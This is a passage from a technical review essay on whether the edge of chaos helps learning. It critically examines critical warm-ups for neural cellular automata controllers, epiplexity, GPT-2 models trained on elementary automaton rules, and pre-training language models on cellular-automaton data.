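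By contrast, Vock and Meisel's earlier paper, *Critical dynamics governs deep learning* (2025), measured 80 trained image classifiers and found that those closer to criticality were more accurate. All 80 were on the chaotic side. The correlation persisted after controlling for model size, but the models also differed in architecture and training recipe, so it does not show that criticality caused the higher accuracy. When Vock and Meisel added a penalty for distance from the critical point to the training objective on MNIST, accuracy improved with all four kinds of starting weights they tried.

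Gradient descent can balance the penalty against classification errors, whereas the local rule does not use the errors and often changes weights in ways that conflict with learning. These results show that a network that starts critical may not stay critical, but they don't establish whether staying critical helps.

### An automaton as a deep network

A neural cellular automaton that runs for 50 steps is a 50-layer network in which every layer has the same weights. Training by gradient descent sends the error back through all 50 steps. If each step shrinks small differences, the early steps barely affect the weight updates, and if each step enlarges them, the early steps dominate the updates.

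For a single cell with one real-valued channel and the rule s(t + 1) = a·s(t), small changes in a cause large changes in the gradient. After 50 steps from a starting value of 1, the state is a⁵⁰ and its gradient with respect to a is 50a⁴⁹, which is 0.29 for a = 0.9, 50 for a = 1 and about 5,300 for a = 1.1.

Sharing weights also changes the theory. The derivation of χ assumed independent random weights in each layer, so that chance imbalances in one layer are unrelated to those in the next. An automaton applies the same rule at every step, so its imbalances repeat, and a pattern of differences that the rule stretches slightly can keep growing. The single-step χ is therefore only a rough guide, and the long-run growth rate of differences is the better measure. The gradient argument also doesn't apply directly to automata with strictly binary cells, because a threshold function has zero slope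 almost everywhere.

Many NCAs add the network's output to the old state, which is a skip connection through time. If the network initially outputs 0, every cell keeps its state, differences between states neither grow nor shrink, and gradients pass through any number of steps unchanged. The elementary automaton Rule 204 likewise never changes a row. An NCA can therefore start with ideal gradients without long-range correlations or avalanches. To show that a critical start helps an NCA, an experimenter would have to compare it with this zero-output start as well as with random weights.

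## Pre-training a neural cellular automaton into a critical state

If a critical start helps deep networks train, it might also help a neural cellular automaton (NCA) that has to run for many steps. Training NCAs for control had proved difficult and unstable, and Guichard expected a critical start to help. He tested this in a 2024 master's thesis at Delft University of Technology by giving NCAs a long correlation length ξ before they learned to balance a pole on a cart.

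### Stable and useless states

If each cell in a row adds w times the sum of its three-cell neighbourhood to its own value, and every cell starts at 1, each step multiplies the whole row by 1 + 3w. With w = −0.01, about 5% of the starting value remains after 100 steps. With w = 0.01, the row grows 19-fold in the same number of steps, and if cell values have a ceiling, every cell eventually reaches it. Changing one weight by 0.02 can therefore determine whether the row goes blank or saturates. Both end states are stable, but neither is useful to a controller, because new input fades in the blank row and has no effect on the saturated one.

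Guichard saw the same problem in Lenia, the continuous relative of the Game of Life, where most parameter settings produce patterns that die out or fill the grid. He wrote that training an NCA directly on a control task "rarely, if ever, works", though he gave no figures. In his experience, training first finds weights that keep the cells stable and then gets stuck there before the automaton learns any control. He took this to mean that NCAs are subcritical by default.

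Zuo, Shi and Liu (2026), in *Where Does Randomness Matter in Neural Cellular Automata?*, counted such failures on a simpler task, growing a picture of a flower or a heart from one cell. When all cells updated together, only three of ten automata could draw the picture after 96 steps. Six of the seven failures had gone completely blank, and this kind of NCA cannot recover from a blank state. In all nine runs with recorded training loss, the loss had been very low at some point, so training had probably found a nearly correct rule in several of the failed runs and then lost it.

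Two simple changes fixed this. All ten automata succeeded when a random half of the cells updated at each training step. Four retrainings of failed set-ups also succeeded with all cells updating together but a lower learning rate. Some of the difficulty therefore comes from how large and how regular the training steps are, and an experimenter can reduce it without changing the starting state. Guichard used a single learning rate throughout.

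Long runs also make gradient-based training harder. *Neural Cellular Automata for ARC-AGI* (2025), which applied NCAs to abstract grid puzzles, found that scoring only the last step can weaken the training signal. Scoring every step helped but favoured solutions that make quick progress over ones that need more complex dynamics. A controller has the same problem because its output matters only after its last update.

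### Balancing a pole with a grid of cells

Guichard built on a Cart-Pole controller that Variengien, Nichele and colleagues published in 2021. Chosen input cells receive the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and rate of turning. After the automaton runs for some steps, the output cells hold an estimate of the future reward for each move, and the controller makes the move with the higher estimate.

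Variengien and colleagues trained the automaton on a simple warm-up task before the control task. They put random numbers into the input cells and trained the output cells to return the average, so that the automaton would learn to carry information from its inputs to its outputs.

According to Guichard, their controller could keep the pole up for hundreds of thousands of steps and coped with damaged cells, noise and missing inputs. They reported that half of their training runs succeeded, but Guichard argued that success here meant only escaping the first trap and doing better than random moves. When he trained their design ten times, one run kept the pole up for more than 500 steps, his threshold for solving the task.

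### Three warm-ups

Guichard compared three ways of preparing the automaton. In all three, each training batch contained lattices drawn from a pool left over from earlier steps and one fresh random lattice, so that the automaton would not lose its ability to settle a random start.

The standard warm-up is the averaging task of Variengien and colleagues, with the inputs always in the same cells. The implicit warm-up uses the same task but picks new input cells at random at every training step, while the output cells stay fixed. Information may then have to reach the output from anywhere on the lattice, which Guichard expected to push the automaton towards criticality.

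The explicit warm-up has no task. The automaton runs for a number of steps with random inputs in random cells, and the program estimates ξ from how the cells' values vary together over time. It then adjusts the weights to reduce 1/ξ. Doubling ξ from 2 cells to 4 lowers this loss by 0.25, but doubling it from 10 to 20 lowers it by only 0.05, so the training signal is strongest when correlations are short.

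Guichard then trained the network for control with double deep Q-learning, in which one copy of the network picks the best next move and a slowly changing second copy estimates its value. This reduces the tendency to overestimate rewards. The estimate has to be right whatever pattern the cells hold, so he averaged the training target over a batch of different lattices. He also stored the first 1,000 moves in a separate memory and kept sampling from them so that the controller would not forget how to handle the start of a run.

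### Results on Cart-Pole

Guichard also added two networks to the original design, which puts raw readings into the cells and uses one network for everything. A small input network expands each reading into several values before it enters the lattice, and an output network calculates the control channel from the other channels after the last update. He trained each version ten times for 3,500 steps and stopped every evaluation at 2,000 Cart-Pole steps.

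| Network | Warm-up | Runs that solved the task | Average score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Standard | 1 of 10 | 52 | 30 |
| Input network added | Standard | 1 of 10 | 50 | 41 |
| Output network added | Standard | 6 of 10 | 194 | 314 |
| Both added | Standard | 9 of 10 | 750 | 685 |
| Both added | Implicit | 10 of 10 | 1,198 | 42 |
| Both added | Explicit, successful warm-ups only | 10 of 10 | 1,364 | 57 |

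The new network produced the largest gain, from 52 to 750 steps with the same standard warm-up. The implicit warm-up then added 448 steps and the explicit one 614. Guichard argued that his pre-training applies to any NCA, but he tested the new warm-ups only on the new network, so their effect on the original design is unknown.

The average score must be taken over the whole of training, because all ten runs with the implicit warm-up reached the 2,000-step limit within 1,800 training steps and stayed there, yet their average is 1,198. It therefore depends on how quickly a run learns and doesn't measure final skill. A run that scored 0 for the first 1,400 training steps and 2,000 from then on would also average 1,200. On this scale, the explicit warm-up's lead of 166 over the implicit one is equivalent to about 290 training steps at full score.

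The strongest result is improved reliability. After the standard warm-up, some controllers reached the limit and then got worse because they let the cart drift slowly to one side until it left the track, but none did this after the implicit warm-up. The standard deviation fell from 685 to 42, far too large a drop to attribute to chance. The other comparisons are less certain. Nine successes out of ten and ten out of ten are statistically indistinguishable, and the 448-step gap between the averages is only about twice its standard error.

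Controllers other than Guichard's also drift to the side. *Emergent Models* (2026) describes a small evolved controller that averaged 737 out of a possible 800 steps but made little use of the cart's position, even though 70% of its training episodes started near the edge of the track. Its dynamics contained moving structures similar to gliders, so carrying information across the cells did not ensure that it used all of that information.

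The implicit warm-up also took longer. The loss dropped sharply as the automaton learned to average its inputs, which happened after 400 to 700 training steps in the standard version and around 1,500 in the implicit version. Control training then needed about 200 more steps to reach the same level as it did after the standard warm-up. Guichard suggested that a critical lattice might carry more information than a simple controller needs.

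### Did criticality cause the improvement?

Guichard's evidence that the implicit warm-up works through criticality is that it produced a larger ξ than the standard warm-up. But the warm-ups also differ in difficulty and variety. An automaton can learn a few fixed routes to the output when its inputs are in fixed cells, but when they are in random cells it has to learn a rule that works wherever the inputs are. Learning such a rule could make control training more reliable even if ξ had no effect.

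Zuo and colleagues also found that automata can benefit from more varied training. They compared automata that all drew the target picture well after 96 steps. Eight of the ten trained only from a single cell had lost the picture by step 4,096, while all ten that had also trained on grids left over from earlier runs kept it. Training on damaged grids as well produced automata that could repair damage. None of these methods was designed to produce a long correlation length.

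The changes in ξ during the implicit warm-up also fit poorly with Guichard's explanation. ξ fluctuated widely and fell towards the end, which he attributed to cells no longer passing on information that the averaging task did not need. The automata therefore started control training some way below their peak ξ, yet all ten succeeded. Guichard did not report whether ξ stayed high once control training began.

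The explicit warm-up provides better evidence for the criticality explanation. It never taught the automaton to average anything, yet its controllers learned even faster, so practice at averaging cannot fully explain the speedup. But the two warm-ups shared other features, including random input positions and a pool of varied lattices, which could have helped in both cases.

The explicit loss can also fall to 0 without any information passing between cells, much as in the lattice that copies one shared signal. This happens if the network adds the same small amount to every cell at every step, whatever the neighbouring cells hold, so that all the cells rise together. Guichard's automata reached values of ξ similar to those from the implicit warm-up, so they did not fully minimise the loss this way, but even a slight common drift would raise ξ. Guichard also did not vary a parameter to look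 for a phase transition.

### The failed warm-ups

The explicit warm-up often failed, depending on the random starting weights. Guichard reported control results only for automata whose warm-up had succeeded, and did not say how many had failed. If automata whose warm-up failed scored about 50, like the original design, a failure rate above roughly one in eight would bring the average for all attempts below the implicit warm-up's 1,198.

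Leaving out the failed warm-ups is defensible in practice, because ξ is known before control training starts and an experimenter can discard a failure and run another warm-up with some extra computing. But the failures were the most useful automata Guichard had for testing the theory, because they had been through the same procedure and ended with a low ξ. If they had then learned Cart-Pole just as well, ξ could not have caused the improvement, whereas poor results would have made the case for ξ much stronger.

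The ten runs with the standard warm-up offered a similar opportunity because their scores varied widely. Guichard compared pictures of the cells in a good controller and a poor one, and noticed that information seemed to spread outwards in all directions in the good one and diagonally in the poor one. Plotting each run's score against its ξ at the end of the warm-up would have been a more direct test.

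### Other ways to prepare a recurrent system

An NCA feeds its own state back in at every step, so it is a kind of recurrent network, and researchers have tried warm-ups on ordinary recurrent networks too. *Gradient Flossing* (2023) adjusts a network's Lyapunov exponents so that gradients neither vanish nor explode. Doing this before training improved speed and accuracy, and continuing it during training helped further on tasks that required connecting events far apart in time. This supports the idea behind Guichard's explicit warm-up, although the method controls how differences grow over time rather than correlations across space.

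*Warming up recurrent neural networks to maximise reachable multistability greatly improves learning* (2021) prepares networks to have many stable states, so that different inputs can leave them in different states. This also improved the learning of long-term dependencies, though the paper notes that not every benchmark would benefit. A network with many stable states can hold a memory without being near the edge of chaos, so a gain from a warm-up is not in itself evidence for criticality.

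Ordinary training without a critical warm-up can also leave an NCA close to the boundary. Kvalsund and Stovold (2026), in *Stability and Geometry of Attractors in Neural Cellular Automata*, trained three automata to maintain a picture of a gecko and estimated their largest Lyapunov exponents as 0, −0.005 and −0.009 per step. At −0.009, a small disturbance takes about 77 steps to shrink by half. None of the three was chaotic. They moved in small, regular oscillations, which naturally have an exponent at or near zero, so these values are not evidence of a phase transition. Guichard did not measure Lyapunov exponents, so it is unclear how close to zero his three kinds of automata were.

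### Evolution and LunarLander

Guichard also trained controllers by evolution, starting from a population of identical copies of an automaton that had been through a successful explicit warm-up. Each mutation changed only about 0.5% of the weights. Runs often reached the 2,000-step limit within 30 generations, though 50 generations took as much computing time as about 2,000 steps of gradient training. The average score was 1,308, with a standard deviation of 399. Guichard suggested that small mutations avoid the abrupt changes in behaviour that make gradient training difficult. He ran no evolution from random weights or from the standard warm-up, so these runs don't show whether the critical start helped.

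He then tried LunarLander, in which a controller has to land a spacecraft on rough ground using eight readings. He tripled the training time and again started from successful explicit warm-ups. Gradient training produced no improvement. Evolution made some progress, but no run reached the score of 200 he required. He had transferred the Cart-Pole automaton without adjusting its size, and he thought it might be too small. Without a comparison group, we can't tell whether the warm-up helped, but it was not enough to make a harder task learnable.

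Other NCAs have since learned LunarLander. In *BraiNCA*, Pio-Lopez, Hartl and Levin (2026) trained a controller with 16 × 16 cells and only local connections. In simulated wind, 84.3% of 1,300 runs succeeded within 10,000 episodes. They do not describe a critical warm-up. Their results are only loosely comparable with Guichard's, because they counted a run as successful if it scored 260 in a single landing, whereas Guichard required at least 200 in 100 consecutive landings.

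More importantly, every cell in their controller receives all eight readings directly, so information does not have to cross the lattice. This removes much of the problem that Guichard's warm-ups were meant to solve. When Pio-Lopez and colleagues added long-range connections, the success rate fell to 77.4%. But in a separate task, where cells had to form a picture from random states, similar connections cut learning time by 31%. Longer-range communication therefore improves performance on some tasks and worsens it on others, as memory does in reservoirs.

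### The missing control experiment

Later studies have not repeated Guichard's comparison of warm-ups, perhaps partly because the university's repository listed the thesis file as under embargo until 23 April 2026. Zhang and colleagues, a group that includes Guichard, cite the thesis and use Cart-Pole, but they tested their automata as fixed reservoirs, not as starting points for training.

A better test would vary only ξ. The experimenter would keep Guichard's network, the pool of lattices, the random input positions and the number of warm-up steps, but replace 1/ξ with a penalty for missing a chosen target, such as 2, 5, 10 or 20 cells. Another group would have the same warm-up with no ξ term, only a limit on how large cell values can grow. If ξ is what matters, controllers with longer targets should learn faster or more reliably. If all the warmed-up groups do equally well, the benefit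 comes from practice on varied lattices and inputs. A group that begins from the zero-output start, with no warm-up, would show whether any warm-up is needed.

Two further checks would connect the result to criticality. Scaling the weights of a prepared automaton up and down, on lattices of several widths, would show whether it sits at a transition. Freezing the automaton and training only the output network would show whether the benefit comes from good fixed features. Guichard suggested that after the explicit warm-up, Cart-Pole training is little more than training a readout, but he did not test this by freezing the automaton.

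The results should include every failed warm-up and report the time taken to solve the task separately from the final score. Ten runs per group are too few to detect modest differences in reliability. Distinguishing a 90% success rate from a 100% one would take about 60 runs per group.

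## Training small transformers on the output of single automaton rules

Guichard tried to make the learner itself critical, whereas the data claim concerns only what the learner is trained on first. The usual argument for it is that data between uniform and random contain patterns that take some work to find, and a model that has found them may be able to reuse what it learned on another task. A model trained only on blank rows learns to output 0 and then has nothing left to learn, while one trained on random bits learns nothing because it can never predict them.

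The argument doesn't show that automata at the edge of chaos produce the most learnable structure, or that learning their patterns helps with other tasks. It also assumes that randomness depends only on the data, but it depends on the predictor too. Rows from rule 30 look like noise, but a model that has learned the rule's lookup table predicts every new row without error.

### Structure relative to a limited learner

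Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, define a measure that takes the predictor into account. Give the learner a time limit T, and consider every program that can calculate the probability of the data X within that limit. The best program minimises

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)],

where |P| is the length of the program in bits and the second term is the average number of further bits that someone with the program needs to specify the data. Epiplexity is the length of the best program. The second term for that program is the time-bounded entropy, the part of the data that stays unpredictable.

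For 1,000 fair coin tosses, the best program assigns equal probability to heads and tails. It is only a few bits long, and the entropy is 1,000 bits. A string that alternates between 0 and 1 also has a short program, but almost no entropy. Because both programs are short, both strings have low epiplexity, as the argument from the two extremes requires.

Nobody can search all programs, so Finzi and colleagues train neural networks and use the loss, the number of bits by which a model falls short of predicting the data perfectly. They record the loss on each batch just before the model trains on it, subtract the final model's loss on the same batch, and add up the differences. With invented numbers for seven batches:

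| Data | Loss before training on each batch (bits) | Final loss per batch | Estimated epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 10, 10, 10, 10, 10, 10, 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Simple repetition | 10, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Patterns that take time to learn | 10, 9, 8, 7, 6, 5, 4 | 4 | 21 |

This shortcut is not rigorous. A stricter method trains a student network on samples from a teacher network and adds up the differences between their predictions. It takes two to ten times as long, but in the reported tests the two methods mostly agreed on which data had more structure.

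Finzi and colleagues then trained transformers to predict the row that an elementary automaton of 64 cells reaches after 48 steps, given only the starting row. Under rule 15, each cell takes the opposite of its left neighbour's value, so after 48 steps it has the starting value of the cell 48 places to its left. The models learned this quickly, and both epiplexity and entropy were low. Under rule 30, the loss never improved, so entropy was high and epiplexity was close to zero. Under rule 54, a class IV rule, the loss kept falling slowly, and epiplexity was high.

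This fits the intermediate-complexity argument well, though the study tested only one rule for each type of behaviour. The result also depends on predicting 48 steps ahead. In another experiment in the same study, a transformer predicted rule 30's row eight steps ahead as well as is theoretically possible, so the same rule looks random to the learner at 48 steps but not at eight.

More computing power can also reduce the structure a model needs to learn. For models that had to predict a later row of rule 54 directly, epiplexity rose with the computing budget, probably because the models were learning about gliders and collisions. Beyond a certain budget, a model that generated the intermediate rows one by one suddenly did better, and epiplexity dropped sharply, because a model that can run the rule doesn't need to learn about gliders.

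Finzi and colleagues stress that high epiplexity does not guarantee that the learned structure will be useful on other tasks. They trained models on chess games written with the final board either before or after the moves. Putting the board first gave higher epiplexity, and the resulting models were better at judging which side had the advantage but no better at solving chess puzzles.

### Generating data at the frontier

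If the right difficulty depends on the learner, it should change as the learner improves. *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) makes the data source adapt in this way by training two transformers together from random weights. A generator writes programs in a minimal language that can express any computation, and a learner learns to predict the bytes those programs output.

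They first considered rewarding the generator for output that the learner found hard to predict, but a program can make any sequence hard to predict by inserting random bytes. They therefore chose a reward based on learning progress. At round 1,000, for example, they compare the learner's weights with those from round 500 and check whether training on a new sequence would move the weights along the same line as that change.

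Suppose a learner has two weights, and since round 500 the first has moved by 2 and the second by 0. A sequence that would push the first weight by 0.5 gets a reward of 2 × 0.5 = 1. Random bytes might push the second weight by 0.5, for a reward of 0 × 0.5 = 0. A sequence the learner has already mastered pushes neither weight, so its reward is also 0. The real reward sums these products over all the weights, after rescaling each one.

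Cowsik and colleagues compared this adaptive method with sampling programs from a fixed distribution that favours short ones. Neither method trained the learner on natural data, but its predictions of text, images, speech and music improved with more computation, and much faster under the adaptive method. By round 512, the generator had found programs for Fibonacci, geometric, quadratic and cubic sequences, while 164 million programs sampled from the fixed distribution included none of these. Fresh learners trained on the output of later generators also showed higher epiplexity and predicted natural data better.

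The learners had fewer than 25 million parameters, and the researchers chose training settings partly by the loss on natural text and DNA. Data from hand-designed grammars also worked better for text and code. Even so, the comparison is good evidence that access to every computable pattern is not enough, and that it matters which patterns a learner is trained on and when. A cellular automaton's distance from the edge of chaos is fixed, so it cannot change as the learner's frontier moves.

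### One GPT-2 for each rule

*Intelligence at the Edge of Chaos* (2024) is the best-known test of the data claim with elementary automata. Zhang, Patel and colleagues trained a separate copy of GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, on the output of each of many elementary rules, then tested which copies were best prepared for tasks unrelated to automata.

The researchers generated the data by running each rule for 1,000 steps from random starting rows and cutting out windows of 60 steps by 100 cells. Each row was one token. One linear layer converted its 100 cells into an input vector for GPT-2, and another converted the output back into a row. The models learned to predict the row either one or five steps ahead. Training lasted up to 10,000 epochs and ended early if the validation loss stopped improving.

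The researchers then froze GPT-2 and trained only new input and output layers for each task. In the easy grid puzzles, 3 × 3 squares changed colour in a fixed order, and the model had to predict the next picture. In the hard version, four kinds of shape changed colour, rotated and moved at the same time. The third task was to predict the next move in chess games between players rated 2200 or higher. The fourth was to find the best move in Nim, a game of taking objects from heaps.

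Nearly all the models solved the grid puzzles if they trained for long enough, so the researchers measured speed. Efficiency was 1 divided by the number of passes needed to reach 80% accuracy, or 20% for Nim. For chess they used final accuracy. They correlated these scores with the Lempel–Ziv complexity of each rule's output, which counts the distinct substrings in a sequence and, like the gzip ratio, is highest for noise:

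| Task | Correlation with complexity (r) | Variation it accounts for (r²) | Rules implied by the p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy grid puzzles | 0.73 | 54% | 100 |
| Hard grid puzzles | 0.39 | 15% | 76 |
| Chess | 0.44 | 19% | 34 |
| Nim | 0.63 | 40% | 45 |

All four correlations are statistically significant. The last column is inferred from each correlation and its p-value, assuming the standard test. Only 88 elementary rules are distinct, so the 100 rules on the easy task must include equivalent ones. Among the paper's examples, rules 110 and 137 are one equivalent pair, and rules 168 and 234 are another. Such pairs are not independent evidence, but any difference between their scores would show how much a score varies by chance.

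The class averages appear as bar charts without numbers. Classes III and IV had higher average efficiency than classes I and II on the grid puzzles, and class IV stood out mainly on chess. In their conference slides, Zhang and Patel (2025) plot chess accuracies for individual rules between roughly 18% and 20.5%, so the best and worst rules differ by only about 2.5 percentage points.

### Is there a sweet spot?

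Zhang, Patel and colleagues concluded that there is a "sweet spot" of complexity, where data are structured but hard to predict. This implies that performance rises and then falls as complexity increases, but the positive correlation of 0.73 shows only the rise. Because Lempel–Ziv complexity is highest for noise, the correlation on its own suggests that rows that look more random prepare the model better. The team's evidence for a fall is that models trained on some chaotic rules, such as 105, 146 and 150, did poorly on the hard puzzles and chess.

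A direct test of the claim would be to fit a curve with a peak and check whether it predicts held-out rules better than a steadily rising curve. Comparing class III and class IV rules with similar Lempel–Ziv scores would also help.

A simpler possible explanation for the rise itself is the amount of training. In the paper's scaling experiments, models needed more data to converge on more complex rules. Rule 168 soon leaves a blank row, so a model trained on it has almost nothing to learn, and early stopping could leave its weights close to their random starting values. Models trained on complex rules would have received many more useful updates. An experimenter could test whether complexity matters beyond that by giving every model the same number of updates, or by comparing models whose weights had changed by similar amounts.

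A random network is also a necessary baseline. Freezing GPT-2 turns it into a fixed feature generator, much like a reservoir, and trained input and output layers can make use of even random features. The appendix plots the score of a randomly initialised transformer as a dashed line, without giving a number. Rules above the line gave useful pre-training, while those below it made the model worse than no pre-training. The correlation doesn't show whether pre-training on a rule helped or hurt, because it would be the same wherever the line lay.

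Nearly every model eventually solved the grid puzzles, so those results show how quickly models adapt rather than what they can learn to do. Faster adaptation is a practical benefit, but it falls well short of the paper's conjecture that creating intelligence may require only exposure to complexity.

### Why rules 105 and 150 are hard

The next row of any elementary rule is exactly predictable, although Zhang, Patel and colleagues suggested that the three weak chaotic rules may be too random to predict. Rules 105 and 150 have unusually simple formulas. Rule 150 outputs the parity of the three cells, which is 1 if an odd number of them are 1 and 0 otherwise. Rule 105 outputs the opposite.

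Parity (rule 150) is hard to learn for a different reason, because knowing one or two of the three cells doesn't help predict the output. A learner therefore can't reduce its error until it uses all three. Under rule 110, a cell becomes 1 in three out of four cases when its right neighbour is 1, and in two out of four when that neighbour is 0, so a learner can start with this partial clue and build on it.

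The GPT-2 models also had to learn which cells were neighbours, because each token was a whole row. The three inputs that determined each output cell were one of 161,700 possible triples among 100 cells. An automaton applies the same rule to every cell, but nothing in this set-up forced the models to apply what they learned about one cell to the others.

Predicting several steps ahead can make the problem much harder. Two applications of rule 150 give a cell the parity of three overlapping triples. Counting positions from the cell itself, the triples are (−2, −1, 0), (−1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 2). Positions −1 and 1 each occur twice and cancel, while position 0 occurs three times and counts once. The result is the parity of positions −2, 0 and 2. Continuing in the same way gives:

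| Steps ahead | Positions whose parity gives the new state | Number of cells |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1, 0, 1 | 3 |
| 2 | −2, 0, 2 | 3 |
| 3 | −3, −2, 0, 2, 3 | 5 |
| 4 | −4, 0, 4 | 3 |
| 5 | −5, −4, −3, −1, 0, 1, 3, 4, 5 | 9 |

The answer five steps ahead depends on nine cells, and a model that has correctly identified eight of them still does no better than guessing. The answer four steps ahead depends on only three cells, so the difficulty does not increase steadily with distance into the future, as it would if chaos were simply erasing the information.

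Theoretical work supports this explanation. *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (2024) traces the difficulty to the gradient. Different parities are uncorrelated on random inputs, so the averaged training signal contains very little information about which one is correct. Working through intermediate steps removes the problem. For rule 150, this would mean producing the five rows one at a time, each from three-cell parities. *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (2024) proves that when a transformer fits a function like a long parity, it sits in a very steep minimum, where small changes to the weights raise the loss sharply. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) similarly argues that curvature increases with the number of bits in the parity.

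Gradient descent can learn a three-cell parity, however. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022) found that it could learn parities of two to four bits among up to 30 inputs on many kinds of network, if the learning rate suited the problem. Zhang, Patel and colleagues used one initial learning rate for all rules. In parity training, the loss also tends to improve little for a long time and then drop suddenly, so early stopping might have ended training too soon.

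*Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (Gray, 2026) gives direct evidence that rule 150 is learnable. Gray proved that a single transformer block can implement any three-cell rule, then trained a two-layer transformer on rule 150 with the output for one of the eight neighbourhoods hidden. The model had to infer the hidden output from its effects on later rows. Only 8 of 80 runs succeeded within 50 passes through the data. On the cases that had failed at first, 47 of 60 runs succeeded with 220 passes.

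*Slower Generalization, Faster Memorization* (2026) trained models on three elementary rules with the same starting rows and settings, and classed rule 110 as easy, rule 90 as intermediate and rule 150 as hard. The gap between rules 90 and 150 comes from their sensitivity to single cells rather than from randomness, since both rules are chaotic and produce rows that look like noise. In a random neighbourhood, the average number of cells whose flip would change the output is 1.75 for rule 110, 2 for rule 90 and 3 for rule 150.

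The Lyapunov exponent measures how sensitive a rule is to small changes over a whole run. Chaotic rules can thus be harder for a transformer to learn because their outputs react to changes in more of their inputs, not because their data lack structure.

Rule 146 is a less clear case. Its table differs from rule 150's only for the neighbourhood 010. Runs of three or more 1s shrink by two cells at each step, and once they are gone, rule 146 gives the same outputs as rule 18. Rule 18 in turn acts like rule 90, a two-cell parity rule, in regions where every second cell is 0. All three weak rules therefore involve parity, though rule 146 does so less directly.

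The general argument for intermediate complexity still holds. If a model cannot learn rule 150 within its training budget, the rule's output teaches it little, whatever the reason. But it does not follow that the rule is too chaotic. To check whether chaos is the cause, researchers could report how accurately each model predicted its own automaton, and test whether chaotic rules with formulas that are easier to learn, such as rule 30, also give poor results.

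### Does attention reveal a richer solution?

Zhang, Patel and colleagues also asked why a rule with only eight entries should teach a model anything transferable. They argued that models trained on complex rules learn the table and also combine information from earlier rows. As evidence, they reported that average attention to the last ten rows rose with the complexity of the rule (r = 0.66). The model for rule 179, which alternates between two patterns, attended to every other row.

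The average attention weight over the last ten rows is a poor measure of whether a model uses the rows before the current one. A model's attention weights add up to 1 across all the rows it can see, so this average is at most 0.1. The ten rows include the current one, so a model that attended only to the current row, which is all it needs for the rule table, would reach that maximum. Attention spread evenly over 60 rows would give 0.017, and the reported averages run from about 0.02 to 0.08. A higher average therefore shows only that attention is concentrated on recent rows.

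Attention may not matter for the table, because the last token contains every cell of the current row. The other layers could compute the next row from that token regardless of where the model attends. A better test would be to remove or scramble the earlier rows in a trained model's input and check whether its predictions get worse.

Models trained on rows in scrambled order took much longer to learn the easy puzzles, and some never reached 80% accuracy. The way rows change over time therefore matters, not just the patterns within each row. This is consistent with the models learning something from the dynamics, but learning the eight-entry table is also a way of learning the dynamics.

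Models trained to predict one step ahead also did better on the later tasks than those trained to predict five. This surprised the researchers, who had expected the one-step task to be too easy. Five steps may have been too hard. In *Learning Elementary Cellular Automata with Transformers* (2024), models made useful predictions when skipping one step but struggled when skipping two or three.

### Reviews and later use

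*Intelligence at the Edge of Chaos* appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2025. Sakamoto's lecture slides on the paper list its November 2024 review scores as four 6s, meaning marginally above the acceptance threshold. The Decoder's press article *Edge of Chaos* presented the sweet spot as the main finding.

The paper misreports earlier work in a way that favours its thesis. It cites Mitchell and colleagues' 1993 study as finding that rules near the edge of chaos are more capable of complex tasks, but that study failed to reproduce Packard's result.

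Later researchers have tended to build on the result without repeating the comparison between rules. Finzi and colleagues cite it as agreeing with their measurement of high epiplexity for rule 54. The agreement is loose, because Finzi's models predicted 48 steps ahead from a single row, while the GPT-2 models saw several successive rows and predicted one or five steps ahead. *Structural priors for data-efficient language learning* (2026) chooses the random weights of its neural cellular automata to avoid both uniform and noisy behaviour, expecting these to teach less. Because it leaves out these extremes, it cannot test whether they are worse. Lee and colleagues used a wider range of complexity and found that the best level depended on the text used in later training.

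*PRECOCIAL* (Gu, Payani and Ellis, 2026) includes a cellular automaton among the 28 generators in a hand-written training programme, on the grounds that "edge-of-chaos rules maximise transfer". Pre-training small models on the whole programme improved later results on three of four text and code collections and made them slightly worse on the fourth. Because the models were trained on all 28 generators, the experiment doesn't show whether the automaton contributed to the gains.

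## Training language models on neural cellular automata before text

Zhang, Patel and colleagues trained each small transformer on a single rule, which the model could learn once and store in its weights. Lee and colleagues used a new random rule in every training sequence, so a model had to infer each rule from the sequence. They also used far larger models, with up to 3 billion parameters, and then trained them on billions of tokens of ordinary text.

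The best-known forerunner of this early stage, called pre-pre-training, is *Between Circuits and Chomsky* (2025), in which Michael Hu and colleagues trained models on a language with many types of bracket. Every opening bracket must eventually close, but different types may cross, so ([)] is correct. After this training, a model with 1 billion parameters needed 33% fewer tokens of text to reach the same loss, though this figure came from a single run.

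### From a random rule to a sequence of tokens

Lee's automaton is a 12 × 12 grid that wraps around at the edges, and each cell holds one of ten states. A small network reads a cell's 3 × 3 neighbourhood and scores each state. The choice of new state is slightly random, but the top-scoring state nearly always wins. The network has a few hundred weights, whereas a rule table for this neighbourhood would have a billion rows.

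The program draws those weights at random rather than training them, runs the automaton from a random grid, and keeps the run only if the gzip ratio is above 50%. It then draws new weights for the next sequence.

To turn a run into tokens, the program cuts each grid into blocks of 2 × 2 cells and combines the four states in each block into one number. A block with 3 and 0 in its top row and 7 and 1 below becomes 3 + 0 × 10 + 7 × 100 + 1 × 1,000 = 1,703. There are 10,000 possible blocks, so there are 10,000 tokens. Each grid becomes 36 tokens plus a marker at each end. A sequence of 1,024 tokens holds about 27 successive grids, and the 164 million tokens in the main experiments make up roughly 160,000 sequences, each with its own rule.

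The next state of a block depends on the 4 × 4 patch around it in the previous grid. That patch touches the block's own earlier token, 38 positions back, and the eight tokens around it. The first grid is random, so no model can predict it better than chance, which gives an average loss of log₂ 10,000 ≈ 13.3 bits per token. A model could predict almost every token from the second grid on if it knew the rule, but it has to infer the rule from the grids so far. Lee and colleagues see this as practice for text, where a model also has to pick up patterns from context.

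After this stage they discarded the token embeddings and the output layer, because the automaton's tokens don't correspond to words. They kept all the other weights and trained the whole model on text.

### Gains on text

Lee and colleagues compared four kinds of early stage, all of the same length, with no early stage at all. Besides automata and brackets, they used two collections of web text, C4 and the more educational FineWeb-Edu. These are the final perplexities of the models with 1.6 billion parameters:

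| Main training text | No early stage | Brackets | Web text (C4) | Automata | Gain from automata |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenWebText (web pages) | 14.66 | 14.36 | 14.69 | 13.82 | 5.7% |
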